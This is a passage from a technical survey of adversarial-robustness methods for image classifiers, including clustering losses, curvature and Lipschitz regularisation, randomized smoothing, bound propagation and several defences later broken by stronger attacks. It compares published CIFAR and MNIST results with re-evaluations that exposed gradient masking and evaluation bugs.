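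Adv-DPNP produced much tighter and better separated clusters than TRADES. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, its ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them was 0.084, compared with 0.254 for TRADES. The smallest angle between two class centres was 94.5°, compared with 74° for TRADES and 96° in the ideal arrangement. But its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.18%, against 49.00% for TRADES, a difference of 18 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP again had the tightest clusters of the adversarially trained networks, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.39%, lower than two of the four older methods, the best of which reached 25.73%.

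The baselines do not support a simple link between cluster tightness and robustness either. Plain adversarial training produced tighter clusters than TRADES on CIFAR-10 (a ratio of 0.161) but was slightly less robust under AutoAttack.

Adv-DPNP's more convincing benefit is clean accuracy. It reached 84.63% on CIFAR-10, 3.3 points above TRADES at almost the same robustness and 0.9 points above plain adversarial training. The method changes several things at once, so the clustering terms may not account for the whole gain.

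### A separation method that mostly rescales

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, tried to separate classes in another way. For each image, their method NNPRAT finds the nearest feature z* from another class and is meant to remove whatever the image's own feature z has in common with it. The published formula is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^*\rangle}{\|z\|^2}\,z$$

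This formula subtracts a multiple of z, so it changes the feature's length but not its direction. Removing the shared part would require subtracting a multiple of z* instead. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.001 and a neighbour that closely resembles z, the feature shrinks by about 0.1%. It is hard to see how that could separate the classes, unless the code does something different from the formula.

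On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, NNPRAT had the best accuracy of the methods compared under 20-step PGD, but its 49.14% under AutoAttack was below TRADES at 49.37% and the best competitor at 50.50%. The results under the two attacks differed more with a larger network, where NNPRAT led TRADES by 1.75 points under PGD but trailed it by 1.61 under AutoAttack.

The method's strongest result is on CIFAR-100, where its 26.31% accuracy under AutoAttack is the highest in the comparison. But one of the CIFAR-100 figures looks wrong, because accuracy was higher under 100-step PGD (32.34%) than under 20-step PGD (31.55%). Singh and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain some of the gains.

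### Gains under PGD and under AutoAttack

| Clustering or separation term | Compared with | Change under PGD | Change under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss, CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' network | +2.99* | +3.37 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' larger network | +7.96* | −0.56 |
| Vehicle and animal groups, best version | Same training without the penalty | +2.42 | +0.63 |
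| Vehicle and animal groups, last epoch | Same training without the penalty | +1.28 | +1.31 |
| Adv-DPNP, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | +0.50 | +0.18 |
| Adv-DPNP, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | +0.63 | +0.33 |
| NNPRAT, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | +0.80 | +1.65 |
| NNPRAT, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MART | +1.23 | +1.18 |
| NNPRAT, CIFAR-10, larger network | TRADES | +1.75 | −1.61 |

*Changes are differences between the originally published robust accuracies, in percentage points. NNPRAT builds on MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.*

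Most of the gains under AutoAttack are no larger than the differences between papers' baselines. For plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues report 46.58%, Singh and colleagues list 47.63% and Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report 48.20%. A new term can therefore seem to add a point or more just because its baseline was poorly tuned. A small real benefit is plausible, and a well-designed term might achieve more, but extra data has a much clearer effect. The 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images scores about 10 points higher than these ResNet-18 baselines.

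AutoAttack can also overstate a gain. MeanSparse, a method that developers add to a network after adversarial training, removes small deviations of the features from their average. It resembles clustering, except that the average is not specific to a class. The removal step gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the evaluators replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. The rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give these results:

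| Network | AutoAttack without MeanSparse | AutoAttack with MeanSparse | Adapted attack with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the adapted attack turned an apparent gain of 1 to 2 points into a small loss.

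## Which other methods without adversarial examples hold up?

Strong attacks have broken every clustering loss tested against them in networks trained only on clean images. This could mean that clustering is the wrong training goal or that no network becomes robust without adversarial examples, but results from other methods count against the second explanation. Some methods that limit how strongly a network responds to changes in the image have kept part of their robustness under AutoAttack, and others come with proofs of robustness.

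### Curvature regularisation

Adversarial training makes the loss surface around each image less curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so the extra steps found much more damaging perturbations. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step in a fixed direction was almost as effective as 20 steps that could change direction.

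To find out whether a straight surface helps robustness, they approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Write g for its gradient, ν for its largest curvature and c for the rise in loss that changes the prediction. Any perturbation r that fools the network then satisfies

$$\|r\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

If ‖g‖ and c are both 1 and the surface is almost straight, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1. A curvature of 4 lowers the bound to 0.5, and a curvature of 24 lowers it to 0.25.

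CURE trains a network by penalising any change in the gradient over a short step in the gradient-sign direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because the loss curves strongly in only a few directions and the gradient tends to point towards them. In an ordinary network, the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE is a borderline case of training without adversarial examples because it uses the same gradient-sign direction as an attacker.

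After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, CURE networks lost less than 3 points when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on them:

| CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 | Clean | Published robust accuracy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11% | 41.4% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

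The CURE rows resemble the adversarially trained row, and Square Attack is again weaker than the gradient-based attacks. The original evaluation was also careful. Raising PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and its accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack was 44.5%.

CURE is still a poor substitute for adversarial training. With a network about the size of a ResNet-18, Wong and colleagues' one-step adversarial training reaches 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 10 points more than CURE, and its clean accuracy is also higher. But CURE shows that a network can become moderately robust without being trained to classify attacked images.

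### Lipschitz-constrained networks

The evidence for CURE's robustness is that the attacks tried against it failed. A network with a known Lipschitz constant L can instead be proven robust, because L limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the output. Clustering losses don't constrain L, which was the main gap in the theory behind ClusTR.

Suppose L applies to the whole vector of class scores. A perturbation δ then moves that vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of the top score s₁ over the runner-up s₂ shrinks fastest when one falls as much as the other rises, and in that case a move of length d cuts the lead by √2·d. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

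$$r = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57 in the ℓ2 norm.

It is hard to build a network with a small L that can be verified. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each of 18 layers can double a distance, the product is 262,144. In Lipschitz-constrained networks, no layer can stretch distances, so the product is at most 1. The layers can use orthogonal matrices, for example, which only rotate and reflect vectors. Training uses clean images and a loss that rewards a large lead for the correct class.

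An ℓ2 radius is hard to compare with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.57 covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 2.6 brightness levels. Covering changes of up to eight levels takes a radius of 1.74, which requires a lead of about 2.5 when L is 1. Percentages at a small ℓ2 radius are therefore a poor guide to how a network would rank under AutoAttack at 8/255.

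### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which in its basic form generates no adversarial examples, gives a certificate for almost any classifier, however sharply its output changes. The smoothed classifier classifies many copies of the image, each with different random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Developers usually train the underlying network on noisy images too, so that it classifies these copies accurately.

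Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard certificate in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog" and the other 10% "truck". The radius is then 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

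The formula assumes the worst case, a flat boundary between frog and truck. If 90% of the noisy copies land on the frog side, the image lies 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary. An attacker who moves the image that far, onto the boundary, makes the two answers equally common. If the boundary were curved and the probabilities were the same, the attacker would have to move the image at least as far.

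Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and calculates the radius from a lower bound, which limits how large the radius can be. Even if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. More noise allows larger radii, and at σ = 1 a p_A of 0.96 would give a radius of 1.74. But pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise that strong hides most of the image.

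Cohen and colleagues used randomized smoothing to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so that radius allows every value to change by only a third of a brightness level, compared with four levels under the usual ℓ∞ budget. Smoothing is also slow, since one prediction can take 1,000 passes through the network.

### Training on provable bounds

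Certificates can also address the ℓ∞ budget directly. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the whole range an attacker could reach and passes these ranges through the network. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, the budget is 0.1, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output then lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Repeating this arithmetic through every layer gives a lower bound on the true class's score and an upper bound on every other class's score. Training lowers the loss on these worst-case scores, which accounts for every allowed perturbation without generating adversarial examples.

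On MNIST, training for provable bounds beat adversarial training. The most robust of the nine networks that Croce and Hein tested was trained this way. At a budget of 0.3, it kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound of 93.32%, so the true value is known to within 0.64 points, far more precisely than for any clustering defence.

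The success did not carry over to harder images. The ranges become too wide over many layers because they are calculated as if an attacker could push each unit in a layer to its worst value separately. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Zimmermann and colleagues still described certified defences as less robust than adversarial training in 2022.

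### Prototypes with a limit on stretching

If clustering failed because nothing limited L, the obvious repair is to combine class centres with a limit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, comes closest to testing this. Their method does not use a clustering loss to shape the features, but it does classify by the nearest prototype. It works in two stages:

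1. Train a small network f with cross-entropy on clean images, plus a penalty on stretching. For each image x, draw a neighbour x′ by adding Gaussian noise, and add to the loss

$$\lambda\Big[\|f(x)-f(x')\|^2 - L^2\|x-x'\|^2\Big]_+$$

2. Freeze the network and learn one prototype per class. Each prototype is itself an image, which starts as a random training example and passes through the network like any other.

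The penalty is zero when the distance between the features is at most L times the distance between the images. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032 and the weight λ to 10. The neighbours are random, so the method needs no adversarial examples. The penalty adds only one forward pass per batch.

The intended certificate uses the distance d₊ from the image's feature to its own prototype and the distance d₋ to the nearest wrong one. If the network obeyed the limit around the image, no perturbation shorter than (d₋ − d₊)/(2L) could change the answer. This formula is simpler than Proposition 1's but sometimes guarantees a smaller radius. For the earlier frog feature at (1, 2), with centres at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), it gives 0.82/L instead of 1/L.

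At the chosen settings, the trained networks exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. The average stretch was 0.028 on MNIST, just under the target, but 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the networks' robustness as empirical, not certified.

The true constants are probably much larger than these averages, because random noise seldom points in the direction a network stretches most. The CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 input values to 64 feature values. If it is roughly linear over the range of the noise, its largest stretch must be at least √(3072/64), or about 7, times its typical stretch in a random direction. L would then be at least 0.56, over 17 times the target. The same calculation for MNIST gives about six times the target, although the average there appears to meet it.

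A stronger penalty reduces violations but substantially lowers clean accuracy. Raising λ from 1 to 100 on CIFAR-10 cut violations from 100% to 40% of pairs, but clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 30.7%.

Khan and colleagues attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, the network with both the penalty and the prototypes kept 52.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.20, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. The average ℓ2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool the prototype classifier rose from 1.57 to 2.93. These results are a real improvement over no defence, but Mądry and colleagues' network keeps far more accuracy, even at the larger budget of 0.3.

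On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.194 to make the prototype classifier misclassify an image, with or without the penalty. That is close to the 0.17 for Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis network and far below the 0.63 for an adversarially trained one. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prototype classifier would keep little accuracy at 8/255.

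One possible reason is that a network can reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its features, which doesn't make the classifier more robust. The penalty must have done more than that on MNIST, since the attack needed larger changes, but there is no sign that it did on CIFAR-10.

The evaluation was also fairly weak. PGD used only one random start, and nobody has published an AutoAttack result. Khan and colleagues attacked the prototype classifiers using their distance-based loss and the other classifiers using cross-entropy, so part of the apparent benefit of prototypes may come from the choice of attack. They also report that in early experiments they mistakenly included the stretching penalty in the loss that the attack maximised, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

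### Copying the gradients of robust networks

Adversarially trained networks also differ from ordinary ones in the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. When plotted, it loosely resembles the image, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) trains for this trait directly. Its method, JARN, adds a second network that learns to distinguish real images from gradients, and trains the classifier to produce gradients that the second network classifies as real images. "Adversarially" in the title refers to this contest between the two networks. JARN adds random noise to its training images but generates no adversarial examples.

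On CIFAR-10, JARN reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 15.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Training with the noise alone gave 7.5% under the same attack. Croce and Hein later reduced JARN's accuracy to 0.26% with AutoAttack.

The original results already showed that the attack needed more steps, because accuracy was still falling quickly, from 50.0% after 5 steps to 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, which takes 100 steps, alone reduced accuracy to 2.06%. Chan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, and these fooled the model less often than the white-box attack did. They concluded that masking was not the cause of the reported robustness, and they may well be right. Square Attack, which uses random search, left accuracy at 71.43%, so following the gradient was much more effective.

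Nobody seems to have re-tested JARN's MNIST result. Chan and colleagues measured 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3, about 4 points above the best MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison. Given what happened on CIFAR-10, that figure deserves little trust.

Chan and colleagues also tried an older penalty that makes the gradient small instead of image-like. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 0%. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 95.7%, which suggests the penalty was too weak to constrain the network much, so this result doesn't rule out all penalties on gradient size. But a small gradient at the image also doesn't determine the gradient a short distance away, which is what CURE controls.

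### Learning from a robust teacher

In *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021) train a student classifier to produce the same saliency maps as a teacher network. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of the true class. In a second phase, the student also learns to concentrate the gradient of its loss on the pixels that matter most to the teacher, starting with the top 90% and narrowing to the top 50%.

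The student never trains on an adversarial example, but both teachers that Sarkar and colleagues tried had been trained with seven-step PGD, so the method as tested still relies on adversarial examples. Sarkar and colleagues report that training the student takes 6 hours, compared with 30 hours for ordinary adversarial training, but the teacher has to be trained first.

The student appeared to perform much better than its adversarially trained teacher, with 90.63% clean accuracy compared with 87.25%, and 59.59% accuracy under 20-step PGD compared with 45.90%. Sarkar and colleagues reported 54.71% for the student even under AutoAttack.

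Zimmermann and colleagues broke this defence by fixing a bug in its evaluation and running a longer attack, which cut robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The bug was in the handling of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread. These statistics should stay fixed at test time, but the evaluation code let them change, so the attack targeted a network that behaved differently from the one it was supposed to fool.

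The AutoAttack figure was probably wrong for the same reason, since AutoAttack searches longer than PGD and should also break a network that PGD breaks this easily. A standard attack gives a misleading result if the evaluator runs it on the wrong version of the network. The corrected result also shows that the student gained little robustness from the robust network. It had learned to match that network's saliency maps on clean images, but this did not control its behavior once an attacker perturbed those images.

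### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), the most prominent recent attempt, reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Those results would have put it level with the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

The defence makes copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, then stacks the copies into one input. A ResNet152 processes the stack, and separate classifiers predict the class from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that an attack on the final output often leaves the middle layers still responding to the original object.

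A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers rather than the average, so badly wrong scores from one layer cannot determine the result.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its released code and found severe gradient masking. The random changes made the loss surface spiky, and CrossMax hindered the attack further. The original evaluation found only 60% of the planted adversarial examples in a version of the binarization test. They then improved the attack in stages, using 100 test images and averaging over ten runs:

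| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average the gradient over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Counting an image as correct only if it survived both this attack and a separate one based on APGD left 10.9% and 13.6%.

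The re-evaluation also had an error at first. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbations could reach 160/255, 20 times the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues corrected the attack, credited Fort with finding the bug and published the figures above. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate script.

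Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks stay within the budget. The corrected figures are consistent with that, since an undefended network's accuracy would normally fall to about zero. But they are upper bounds from a small sample and far below the original claims. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also hypothesised that a model is robust if attacks on it produce changes people can interpret. Some successful perturbations did look like the target class, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, yet the network was still easy to fool.

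Sun and colleagues' feature paths rely on the same observation about middle layers and have been tested only against an attack on the final output. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the average of several layers' predictions, the evidence of the true class in those layers offered little protection. Feature paths would probably lose much of their 44.17% robust accuracy under a similar attack.
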